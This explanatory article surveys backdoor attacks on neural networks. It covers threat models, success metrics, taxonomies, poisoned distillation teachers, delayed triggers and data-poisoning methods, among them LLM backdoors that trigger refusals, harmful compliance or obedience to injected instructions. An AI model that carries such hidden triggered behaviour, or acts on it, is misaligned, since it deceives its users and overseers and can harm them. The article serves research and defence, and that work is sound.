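# Threat models for backdoor attacks on neural networks, from poisoned data to poisoned teachers

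## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and what does a threat model have to state?

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden conditional behaviour that an attacker has put into a neural network. On ordinary inputs, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor. When an input contains a feature that the attacker chose in advance (the trigger), the network does what the attacker wants instead (the target behaviour). A trigger can be a pattern of pixels, a phrase or a topic of conversation.

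A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them by making repeated small corrections on examples. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, and they are very hard to read from the weights. A backdoor is one of the many patterns the weights encode, so there is usually no suspicious line of code to find.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, wrote the idea down as a condition on the input. Let $P(x)$ equal 1 if the input $x$ carries the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the network that honest training would have produced. A backdoored network $g$ then behaves like this:

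$$g(x) \approx f(x) \ \text{ if } P(x)=0, \qquad g(x) = t(x) \neq f(x) \ \text{ if } P(x)=1$$

Here $t(x)$ is the output the attacker wants, which in the simplest case is the same for every input. The "≈" is loose because the attacker only needs $g$ to be accurate enough on clean inputs for the user to accept it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that whether a classifier is clean depends only on its behaviour. If a classifier is clean, so is any other that gives the same label on every input, however different its weights.

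Suppose a company trains a street sign classifier to read any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. The buyer tests the classifier on a few thousand photographs, none of which shows the sticker, and finds it accurate. An attacker who could change the architecture could add a small second network that detects the sticker and overrides the first. But buyers usually specify the architecture, so the attacker has to find weights that make the ordinary network classify normal signs correctly and misread stop signs with the sticker.

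In language models, the trigger is text instead of a sticker. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained chat models to refuse harmless requests with a fixed sentence whenever the request contained a rare two-letter string. Without the string, the models answered almost every request. Refusal is a mild target behaviour that researchers like partly because it is easy to count. The same method can make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

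### Measuring a backdoor

Most papers report some selection of three numbers. Write $x^{*}$ for the input $x$ with the trigger inserted and $y$ for the correct answer to $x$:

- Clean accuracy is $\Pr[g(x)=y]$ on inputs without the trigger. For language models a score on a standard benchmark usually stands in for it.
- Attack success rate is $\Pr[g(x^{*}) \text{ shows the target behaviour}]$.
- False trigger rate is $\Pr[g(x) \text{ shows the target behaviour}]$, again on inputs without the trigger.

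Even the definition of the success rate varies between papers. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define it over the whole test set, whereas *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) leaves out inputs whose true class is already the target. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would score 10% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

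A bigger problem is that a high success rate does not necessarily indicate a backdoor. Suppose the target behaviour is refusal, and someone tests four models on 100 harmless requests, using three versions of each request. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Refusals with the trigger | Refusals with some other rare string | Refusals with nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
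| Model that refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Precise backdoor | 97 | 3 | 2 |
| Sloppy backdoor | 97 | 95 | 2 |

The model that refuses everything has the highest success rate, 100%, although it has no hidden condition and nobody would deploy it. The last column makes this problem obvious. The sloppy backdoor is harder to catch because it behaves normally on plain requests, and only the middle column shows that it reacts to almost any odd string. The false trigger rate therefore depends a good deal on which trigger-free inputs the evaluator tries.

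A backdoor can respond to strings other than its intended trigger. When Sumit and colleagues always put the trigger at the end of the request, their backdoored versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, refused 99.5% of triggered requests and 0.3% of plain ones. But the models also refused 99.0% of requests that ended with one of six other two-letter strings. They had learned to refuse whenever a short, odd string came last. This works well enough for the attacker, but it makes the backdoor much easier for a stranger to trigger by accident.

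Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one guards against another error, which is crediting the backdoor with results that a clean model also produces. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks on text classifiers in which the trigger is a writing style, such as poetry. On a sentiment dataset, poisoned models gave the attacker's label to 93% of the restyled sentences, and clean models did so for 79%. About a fifth of the restyled sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and in some others the rewriting had changed the sentiment, so the attacker's label was correct. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two success rates, which is 14 points here. For a backdoor triggered by an inserted word on the same dataset, the difference is 91 points.

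Researchers also have to decide what counts as the target behaviour. Sumit and colleagues count only responses that open with the exact refusal they implanted. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) mainly use another language model to judge whether a response is a refusal, which catches paraphrases but also refusals unrelated to the attack. Success rates from different papers can rarely be compared without checking which responses were counted.

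### Three things that are not backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network without a backdoor gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". Their attacker searches for a weakness that training left by accident, while a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can choose a convenient trigger for it. The two can still look similar from the outside. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes universal perturbations in its taxonomy of attacks. These are single patterns that cause misclassification when added to most images, much as a trigger does. They differ from triggers because somebody has to have planted a backdoor. A "trigger" that works equally well on an unpoisoned model, like some of the writing styles above, is therefore an adversarial attack.

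Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the resulting model acquires behaviour the attacker wants. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also make a model worse at everything, for instance by filling a spam filter's training set with misleading emails. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics, which a competent backdoor does not change.

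Prompt injection does not change the model. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or document that the model will read. Some attacks have features of both prompt injection and backdoors. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a "training-free" backdoor, in which the attacker writes the conditional instruction into the chat template, a file that comes with a language model and formats each conversation before the model sees it. To the user, the model behaves as if it had a backdoor, but inspecting the weights would reveal nothing. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes a true backdoor whose target behaviour is to obey injected instructions. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model obeys an injected instruction if it comes with the trigger.

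### What a threat model has to state

"This defence stops backdoors" means little until one knows who the attacker is and what the defender can see. A threat model is the statement that supplies this. For a backdoor attack it has to cover at least the following:

- What the attacker wants. This includes the target behaviour, the inputs it should affect and how much loss of clean accuracy the attacker can afford. Some attackers want one particular wrong answer, and others are content with any wrong answer.
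- What the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data, architecture and settings, from black-box attackers, who know next to nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box covers everything in between.
- Where the attacker gets in, and how far. The options include the training examples, their labels, the training code, the finished weights and the inputs at the time of use.
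- What the victim controls, such as the architecture, the choice of data or the training run itself.
- What the victim can inspect. Abbasi and colleagues separate defenders who hold the training data from those who hold only the model, and defenders who can open the model from those who can only query it. A trusted set of clean examples also matters, since many defences need one.

The extent of the attacker's control often isn't specified carefully enough. Earlier work on language models tended to assume that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. If so, a fixed percentage badly overstates what an attacker needs against a large model, and the threat model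 should give the number of documents instead.

A threat model can also easily misstate what access the attacker needs at the time of use, which depends on who supplies the trigger. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because the attacker must later present the trigger. This is true of a sticker on a stop sign, but not of a trigger that innocent users supply themselves. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes a published backdoor that makes a model speak negatively whenever a question mentions a certain company. The attacker needs no further access after planting it, because users will mention the company on their own.

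With these details filled in, the street sign example is the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues. The user chooses the architecture and sends a description of it to a trainer, who returns the weights. The trainer is the attacker and may do anything during training, including setting weights by hand, but cannot see the images the user has held back for validation. The user checks only the model's accuracy on those images. Under this threat model, a defence that filters poisoned examples out of the training data is useless because the attacker holds that data.

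### Distillation, and the teacher as a way in

Many developers now take their training targets from another model, the teacher, which gives an attacker another place to introduce a backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning data was used to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families as examples of this practice.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is typically larger and too expensive to serve to many users. The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the teacher runs to produce the student's targets. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, noted that the transfer set can consist entirely of unlabelled data, since the teacher supplies the targets.

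Those answers can be richer than ordinary labels. A hard label names one class: this picture is a BMW. A soft label gives a probability for every class, and the small ones carry information too. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good model gives a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far higher one than of being a carrot. The trouble is that trained networks tend to be so confident that these small probabilities hardly influence the student. The remedy is a temperature $T$. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, its logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

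$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the network's normal output, and a higher $T$ flattens it. Say a sign classifier gives logits of 8 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 2 for "yield". At $T=1$ the probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At $T=4$ they are 63%, 23% and 14%, and the student can learn from the whole ranking.

The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, mixes a term for the hard label with a term for the soft ones:

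$$L = (1-\lambda)\, H\big(y,\, s(1)\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(T)\,\|\,s(T)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,s) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{s_i}$$

$p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $s$ for the student's, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The cross-entropy $H(y, s(1))$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the hard label $y$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when student and teacher agree and grows as their distributions diverge. Hinton and colleagues wrote the soft term as a cross-entropy as well. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the two versions differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution. The student cannot change this entropy, so both versions lead to the same training. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the soft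 term's gradients, which shrink roughly as $1/T^2$. Without it, raising the temperature would also shift the balance towards the hard labels.

The source of $y$ matters a lot for security. If people wrote the labels, the first term pulls the student towards the truth even where the teacher is wrong. With an unlabelled transfer set, every target comes from the teacher, because the developer either drops the first term or, as Sumit and colleagues do in their main experiments, uses the teacher's own responses as $y$.

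Leaving something out of the transfer set does not guarantee that the student won't learn it. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of the digit 3 from the transfer set and distilled a digit classifier. The student still misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and only 14 after an adjustment to a single bias term. The teacher's probabilities on the other digits carried a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like. A backdoor may not transfer as easily through inputs without the trigger, because a 3 shares strokes with a 2 and an 8, while a trigger may share nothing with ordinary inputs.

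Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. The developer can therefore distil in several ways.

In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over all possible next tokens at every position. The developer needs access to those probabilities, and the two models' vocabularies must be the same or at least overlap heavily.

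Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's text. The teacher generates responses to the transfer set, and the student trains on them as it would on human-written responses, without access to the probabilities the teacher assigned to other words. De Muri and colleagues call this black-box distillation, and they call distillation from logits grey-box. These labels describe the developer's access to the teacher, whereas NIST uses the same terms for the attacker's knowledge.

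In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The student trains on its own text because it makes mistakes that the teacher would not, and the teacher's text doesn't show how to continue after them. The loss is often the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,p)$, which penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common implementation scores only the token that the student wrote. A reviewer who reads the training text therefore sees the student's writing but none of the teacher's.

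Dataset distillation keeps the model fixed and compresses the training data, and despite its name it involves no teacher or student. In one case, *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) reduces 60,000 images of digits to 10 synthetic ones that train a network to nearly the same accuracy. De Muri and colleagues, however, use the term for fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs, which is sequence distillation.

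## How are backdoor attacks classified?

A poisoned teacher is one of several ways to put a backdoor into someone else's model. The most useful way to classify these attacks is by what the attacker must control, because that also determines what the victim still controls and what the victim can inspect afterwards.

Two common practices make several of these routes possible. Many developers start with weights that someone else has pre-trained on a large general dataset, then fine-tune them (train them a little further) on their own data. In federated learning, participants each train a copy of a shared model on their own private data, and a server combines the results into the next version.

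| Attacker controls | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Victim still controls | Evidence left to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | A way to get examples into the data the victim collects | Often the features the victim's model relies on, though some attacks do without | Labelling, architecture, training | Poisoned examples with labels that look right; the model |
| Training inputs and labels | The same, plus a say in the labels | Little beyond the task | Architecture, training | Poisoned examples whose labels don't fit; the model |
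| The training run | The victim's agreement to outsource training | Data, architecture and weights, all of which the attacker has | The specification, held-back test data | The finished model only |
| Training code | The ability to change a library the victim uses | None of the victim's data, architecture or weights | Data, architecture, the machines that run the training | The code; the model |
| Pre-trained weights | The ability to publish or alter a model the victim downloads | Usually something about the victim's task | Fine-tuning data and method | The downloaded weights; the fine-tuned model |
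| Stored weights after training | Write access to the model's file or memory | Usually the architecture and weights | All training, and all testing before deployment | A difference from a trusted copy, sometimes only in memory |
| Architecture | The ability to change the design, the compiler or the export tool | The model's structure, but not its training data | Data and weights, including a full retraining | Extra operations, sometimes only in the compiled model |
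| One participant's updates | Control of a participant in shared training | The shared model, which participants receive | How the server combines updates | The updates, unless encryption hides them; the shared model |
| A teacher | Control of a model that the victim distils | Ideally, what sort of inputs the victim will use | The transfer set, the student's architecture and training | The teacher's answers; the student; sometimes the teacher's weights |

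An attack can involve more than one row. A company that trains models for others can both poison the data and adjust the weights. A teacher can acquire its backdoor in any of the other ways, and its owner may not know about it. For example, someone who poisons a public dataset may backdoor a teacher run by a reputable company.

An attacker with more control succeeds more reliably but doesn't necessarily reach more victims. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) rated outsourced training as the easiest case for the attacker, with the highest success rates. They thought poisoned code would reach the most victims, even though an attacker who uses it sees neither the data nor the finished model.

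The last column matters most to a defender. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons collected data has to give the poisoned examples to the victim, while in the other attacks they cover, the attacker can usually keep the trigger secret until using it. Filtering the training data, probably the most obvious defence, therefore helps only against the attacks in the first two rows, and perhaps the last row if the teacher's answers contain signs of the backdoor.

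### Triggers, labels and target behaviours

Attacks that need the same access can still look very different. The main kinds of trigger are:

- A fixed patch, such as a small square in the corner of an image or a sticker on a sign.
- A blended trigger, which covers the whole input faintly. One early attack laid a barely visible cartoon cat over photographs.
- A semantic trigger, which could plausibly be there anyway, such as a pair of glasses, arched eyebrows or a reflection in a window. In text it can be a topic.
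- A syntactic trigger, which is a sentence structure, so that no single word gives it away.
- An input-specific trigger, which differs for every input. The attacker typically trains a second network to generate it.
- A delayed trigger, which works only after some further condition holds.

An attacker's choice of trigger depends partly on how the input reaches the model. Someone who wants to fool a face recognition camera cannot edit the digital image, and Gao and colleagues doubt that a faint pattern would survive changes of angle, distance and light. Glasses worn as a trigger would survive these changes. The choice also affects defences. Abbasi and colleagues find that many tools for reconstructing a trigger from a model work well against reusable patches but perform poorly when the trigger changes with each input.

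Some triggers work only under extra conditions. A class-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. For example, a sticker might affect stop signs but not yield signs. In federated learning, several malicious participants can each plant one piece of a pattern, and only the whole pattern activates the backdoor.

Backdoor attacks can also be classified by how the poisoned examples are labelled. In a dirty-label attack, they carry the attacker's chosen label, so a picture of a stop sign might be labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, every label looks correct, so the examples pass human review, but the attack usually requires more of them. This distinction doesn't fit distillation well, because a backdoored teacher can mislabel a triggered input without anyone having edited the dataset.

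The classic target behaviour is a single class, such as a classifier labelling every image with the trigger "speed limit", whatever else the image shows. An attack on an object detector might instead make it fail to detect a person. In language models, researchers have implanted backdoors that produce refusals, harmful answers and insecure code. Gao and colleagues describe a code-completion model that recommended an outdated encryption mode in contexts the attacker had chosen. When the model controls an agent, the target can be a series of actions. In one traffic simulation, a particular combination of vehicle positions and speeds made a backdoored controller cause a crash.

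A backdoor can also make a network perform a different task. Gao and colleagues cite a network that counts the faces in a photograph but identifies particular people instead when the trigger is present. Measuring accuracy on the advertised task with clean inputs gives very little information about this kind of backdoor.

### Where the published taxonomies disagree

Gao and colleagues divided attacks into six "attack surfaces": code poisoning, outsourcing, pre-trained models, data collection, collaborative learning and post-deployment. These are mostly situations a victim might be in, and they still work well as an initial classification. Most of the attacks they classified were on image classifiers.

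Abbasi and colleagues classify backdoor attacks in computer vision along five axes: injection stage, trigger type, labelling strategy, how the model represents the backdoor internally, and the task. An attack can therefore appear under several headings, which seems right. But an attack can also fall under more than one category on the same axis. For example, they discuss the same attack with input-specific triggers under both data poisoning and injection at inference, when the trained model is in use.

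*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks on machine learning in general. It first classifies them by whether the attacker wants to damage availability, integrity or privacy. For generative models it adds misuse, meaning attempts to get around the owner's restrictions.

They then list what the attacker can do. The list for predictive models has six entries: control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code; query access; and "label limit", a restriction that means the attacker cannot choose the labels. The list for generative models has four. It leaves out label limit, test data and source code, and adds control of resources, such as web pages, that the model reads while in use.

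The differences are easiest to see in cases near a boundary:

| Attack | Gao and colleagues | Abbasi and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious participant in federated learning | Collaborative learning | Parameter modification | Model poisoning |
| Extra branch in the architecture | Pre-trained models | No separate category | Backdoor poisoning |
| Bits flipped in memory | Post-deployment | Parameter modification | No separate category |
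| Clean-label poisoning without a trigger | Data collection | Clean-label, under labelling strategy | Targeted poisoning, separate from backdoors |
| Universal perturbation of a clean model | Not a real backdoor | Injection at inference | Evasion |
| Backdoored teacher in distillation | No category | No category | No category |

Some differences in how backdoors are classified are only differences in labels, but treating architecture as its own class has practical consequences. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) makes it a third class beside data and weights. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers reset every weight in a backdoored image classifier and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while one stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

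Vassilev and colleagues describe architectural backdoors as changes made during training by someone with access to the design or the training environment. This description leaves out compilers and export tools, which Childress and colleagues explain can add a malicious branch to a finished model. A separate row seems justified because retraining from scratch removes only one of the two kinds of backdoor.

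Whether a triggerless attack counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. In the attack that Gao and colleagues describe, training on altered pictures of fish makes a classifier mistake one particular, unaltered picture of a dog for a fish. Because there is no trigger, this is better described as targeted poisoning, which is how Vassilev and colleagues classify it.

None of the three includes a category for distillation. Gao and colleagues use the terms "teacher" and "student", but their teacher is a pre-trained model and their student is a model fine-tuned from it. That student starts with the teacher's weights, while a distilled student may receive only the teacher's answers.

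The closest entry to a poisoned teacher in the NIST index is model extraction, which Vassilev and colleagues classify under privacy. In model extraction, an attacker queries someone else's model and can train a copy on its answers. Distillation works in a similar way, but when the teacher is poisoned, the copier is the victim rather than the attacker. A poisoned teacher could also be classified under data poisoning or supply-chain attacks, though neither category quite fits an attacker who controls the answers in the training data but not the questions.

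### Delayed backdoors

The definition that Gu and colleagues gave depends only on the current input: if it contains the trigger, the network misbehaves. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, call this the "immediacy assumption" and built a backdoor that violates it. Let $P(x)$ again equal 1 when the input contains the trigger, and let $O$ be the number of triggered inputs the model has received so far. In simplified form, the backdoor is active when

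$$P(x)=1 \quad \text{and} \quad O \geq O^{*}$$

where the attacker chooses the threshold $O^{*}$. The same input can therefore get an honest answer in March and a malicious one in June.

One example of a delayed backdoor is a financial chatbot whose trigger is an ordinary question about a certain stock. The chatbot answers sensibly thousands of times and earns its users' trust. After the ten-thousandth such question, it starts urging everyone to buy the stock. Testing would quickly reveal an immediate backdoor with such a common trigger, and an immediate backdoor triggered by the word "the" would ruin the model's accuracy.

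A standard text classifier keeps no memory from one input to the next, so the attacker has to add it. Ding and colleagues attach a small module to the model file. It counts triggers and masks them from the network until the count reaches a threshold. Then it adds a large bonus to the target class's score.

On four text classification datasets, with a threshold of 500 triggers, the attack succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of triggered inputs after activation. This is not very surprising, because the bonus was large enough to override almost anything the network had computed. The more interesting result is that almost no attacks succeeded during the first 400 triggers, and only a few did between 400 and 500.

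The evidence is weaker for the most worrying version, in which the trigger is a common word. Ding and colleagues tested rare letter strings instead, because clean accuracy and attack success rate aren't meaningful when many ordinary test inputs contain the trigger. They showed that the delay works, but not that a common word can serve as the trigger in practice. By default, the counter also resets to zero whenever someone reloads the model, so the backdoor might never activate on a server that restarts often.

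This attack still belongs in the architecture row, with the delay as a property of the trigger. But a defender needs a different test, because someone who loads the model and tries the right trigger only a few times won't find the backdoor. Ding and colleagues concede that a careful manual inspection of the structure could reveal the module. A student distilled during the delay would presumably be safe, since the teacher's answers are still normal and the counter stays in the teacher's file.

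Other backdoors become active under different conditions. Abbasi and colleagues describe models that an attacker has prepared so that flipping a single bit activates the backdoor. Gao and colleagues describe a pre-trained face recogniser with a backdoor aimed at a person the model cannot yet recognise. The backdoor becomes active if the victim later adds that person as a class. They also cite an agent whose malicious actions began several steps after the trigger appeared and continued after it disappeared.

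Some backdoors reappear only after the victim fine-tunes the model. Ding and colleagues do not count these as truly delayed, because the wait ends during training rather than during use. This seems too narrow, since a defender mainly needs to know what event ends the wait and whether a test can reproduce it.

### Is it a backdoor if nobody installed anything?

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe an attacker who can only submit images to a classifier and read the results. This attacker cannot alter the training or the weights, or see other people's queries. They still call the attack a backdoor, one that the attacker "activates" instead of installing.

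To use the classifier for a second task, the attacker runs a program that searches for a mask, a pattern of changes to brightness, colour or shape that pushes two groups of images towards different answers. A wrapper program then applies the mask to each new image, submits it to the classifier and translates the answer. In the first demonstration, a classifier of handwritten digits distinguished the letter A from the letter B, with "4" standing for A and "8" for B, and was correct on 96% of 2,000 letters.

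The second target was a publicly available classifier that labels images as normal or unsafe for work. With the best masks, its labels separated Black from white faces with 86% accuracy. For age (over 25 or not) and gender, accuracy was about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. In all 12 runs on ethnicity, the "unsafe" label came to represent white faces. Cerreta and Costa consider this a hint, but not proof, that the mask exploits a bias the classifier already had.

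The attack takes up to 26 million queries for one mask, and it may also require more than queries. The search concentrates on the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier, and the method that Cerreta and Costa cite for finding those parts normally uses the model's gradients, which an outsider cannot see. They do not explain how their attacker would get the gradients.

This is arguably a backdoor, because the owner doesn't know about the second task and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it. From the outside, it resembles the face-counting network that secretly identifies people.

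But unlike the attacker in that case, nobody here has changed the network. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, $g$ and $f$ are the same function, so the attacked model and the honest one give the same output on every input. Shen and colleagues recommend subtracting the attack's success on a clean model from its success on the poisoned one, which here gives exactly zero.

Gao and colleagues had already discussed universal patterns that fool clean models, which they called a "ghost" backdoor. They distinguished these from real backdoors by noting that an attacker can choose any trigger, while a universal pattern depends on the model, and that triggers usually succeed far more often. The masks also depend on the model, and most of their success rates are modest.

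Cerreta and Costa's attack most resembles adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker finds one perturbation that makes an existing network perform a different task. They say their attack differs because it needs less access, uses simpler masks and relies on existing biases. None of these differences involves putting anything into the model, so the attack is better classed as reprogramming and left out of the table of backdoors. *BadTemplate*, the attack through a chat template, is harder to exclude because the attacker changes a file that the victim then runs.

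The name matters because the remedies differ. A victim of a real backdoor can go back to a trusted copy or retrain without the attacker's contribution. Here the attacker contributed nothing that could be removed, and an honestly retrained classifier might well have the same bias. Cerreta and Costa suggest limiting or monitoring queries, which would make the search for a mask harder. Slightly shifting, blurring, compressing or brightening the images hardly helped, lowering accuracy by about two percentage points at most.

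## What can an attacker do who controls only training data?

Training examples are often the easiest part of a model for an outsider to reach, since many developers collect them from the web, from users or from contractors. The basic attack goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label.
2. The attacker copies some ordinary examples, adds the trigger to each copy and gives it the target label.
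3. The copies end up in the victim's training data.
4. The victim trains and tests the model as usual.
5. Later, somebody presents an input with the trigger.

Let $D$ be the clean examples, $S$ the inputs that the attacker copied, $x^{*}$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ the target label. If $\ell$ is the loss on a single example, the victim's training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

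$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(g_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in S} \ell\big(g_\theta(x^{*}),\, t\big)$$

Honest training would minimise only the first sum. The victim minimises both without knowing it, because the training code treats every example alike.

Both sums can be small at once because they concern different inputs. If no clean example contains the trigger, the first sum barely constrains what the network does when the trigger appears, and a large network has enough capacity to handle those inputs separately. The second sum is also easy to reduce, because the trigger alone predicts the label every time, whereas recognising a stop sign takes many features. The two sums would conflict if ordinary, correctly labelled images often contained the trigger.

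Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors this way in 2017, although their attacker was the hired trainer, who could also adjust the training settings and sometimes had to. For handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in the original images. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They trained another network to read every triggered digit as the next one up, which required it to recognise the digit first. It gave the intended wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

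The street sign version used stickers about the size of a Post-it note. Three backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

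Gu and colleagues had little reason to limit the number of poisoned images, since their attacker held all the data. They point out that the digit attack still worked when only 10% of the training set was poisoned. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry later reproduced the attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes.

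*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was the first real test of an attacker who controls only training data. The attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. The target was a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. To make the system mistake one particular person for another, the attacker needed only five slightly noisy copies of a photograph labeled with the wrong name. This worked on every attempt in ten trials. A more useful backdoor, which works for anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, needed 57 images to succeed about 90% of the time. Other glasses did not trigger it.

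Fifty-seven poisoned images are about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, but they would make up roughly a tenth of the images with the target's name, since the dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average. The second share matters more because an attacker who wants to impersonate someone mainly has to compete with the real photographs of that person.

The choice of trigger also made a big difference. Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images, so that a reviewer would probably miss them, but fully visible when the attack was used. With 57 poisoned images, this worked over 90% of the time for purple sunglasses but only 7% of the time for large black-framed glasses, perhaps because the sunglasses cover more of the face. The attack was less reliable with real glasses worn in front of a camera. Five friends of the researchers posed in sunglasses, and with 40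 poisoned images the attack worked from every angle for two of them. For the other three, it still failed from some angles even with 200. The poisoned images also had to include real photographs of other people in the same glasses.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Wrong labels can expose the basic attack. Turner and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 worst included about 20 poisoned images, many of them plainly mislabelled. A person checking those 300 would probably notice that something was wrong.

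An attacker could try to avoid this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. To make a classifier label any image with the trigger as a bird, the attacker would put the trigger on pictures of birds. This hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues added the trigger to a quarter of the images in a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognise the birds without the trigger, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training error.

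So the attacker has to make the bird harder to recognise. Turner and colleagues did this either by using an image generator to shift the picture slightly towards another class, or by adding a small adversarial perturbation computed on a separate classifier. A person still sees a bird, but the trigger is easier for the network to use than the bird itself. With the second method, 75 correctly labelled images were enough for a success rate above 50% in half of the classes. A less visible trigger that still works after the usual random cropping and flipping of training images required about 300.

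Their measurements during training support this explanation. The network's loss was low on the poisoned images but stayed high on the same images without the trigger, so the network was classifying them almost entirely by the trigger. Making the images harder to classify helps only up to a point. A little random noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suspect that a network trained on noise learns to use the trigger only when the image contains no other useful information, whereas the attacker needs the trigger to override a clear picture of something else.

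Clean-label attacks generally succeed less often than attacks with wrong labels, as *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes, and they have tended to require the attacker to know more. Turner and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker knows the architecture and has similar data, though a weaker version of their attack worked without either. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack that needs only some representative examples of the target class and poisons one training image in 2,000.

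In text, the attacker can hide the trigger as well. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks in which the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words, yet those words still set off the backdoor later. A defender who knew the trigger phrase and searched the training data for it would find nothing. In other attacks, such as FLIP, the attacker changes only the labels and leaves the inputs alone.

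### Poisoned examples without labels

In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels a few examples and adds a much larger number without labels. The network predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on its high-confidence predictions. An attacker who contributes unlabelled images therefore chooses the inputs but cannot directly set their labels.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that this attacker can still get a chosen image misclassified. Say the victim's labelled data contains a picture of a bird, $u$, and the attacker wants the network to call a certain picture of a dog, $v$, a bird. The attacker contributes a series of images that fade from one to the other:

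$$b_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,v, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The network soon learns that $u$ is a bird, because somebody labelled it. The first blended image looks almost the same, so the network predicts "bird" for it too and starts training on that prediction. This makes the network likely to predict "bird" for the next image, and the label spreads along the series until it reaches the dog. In one run that Carlini tracked, the network classified the bird correctly after about ten passes through the data and classified the dog as a bird after about 80.

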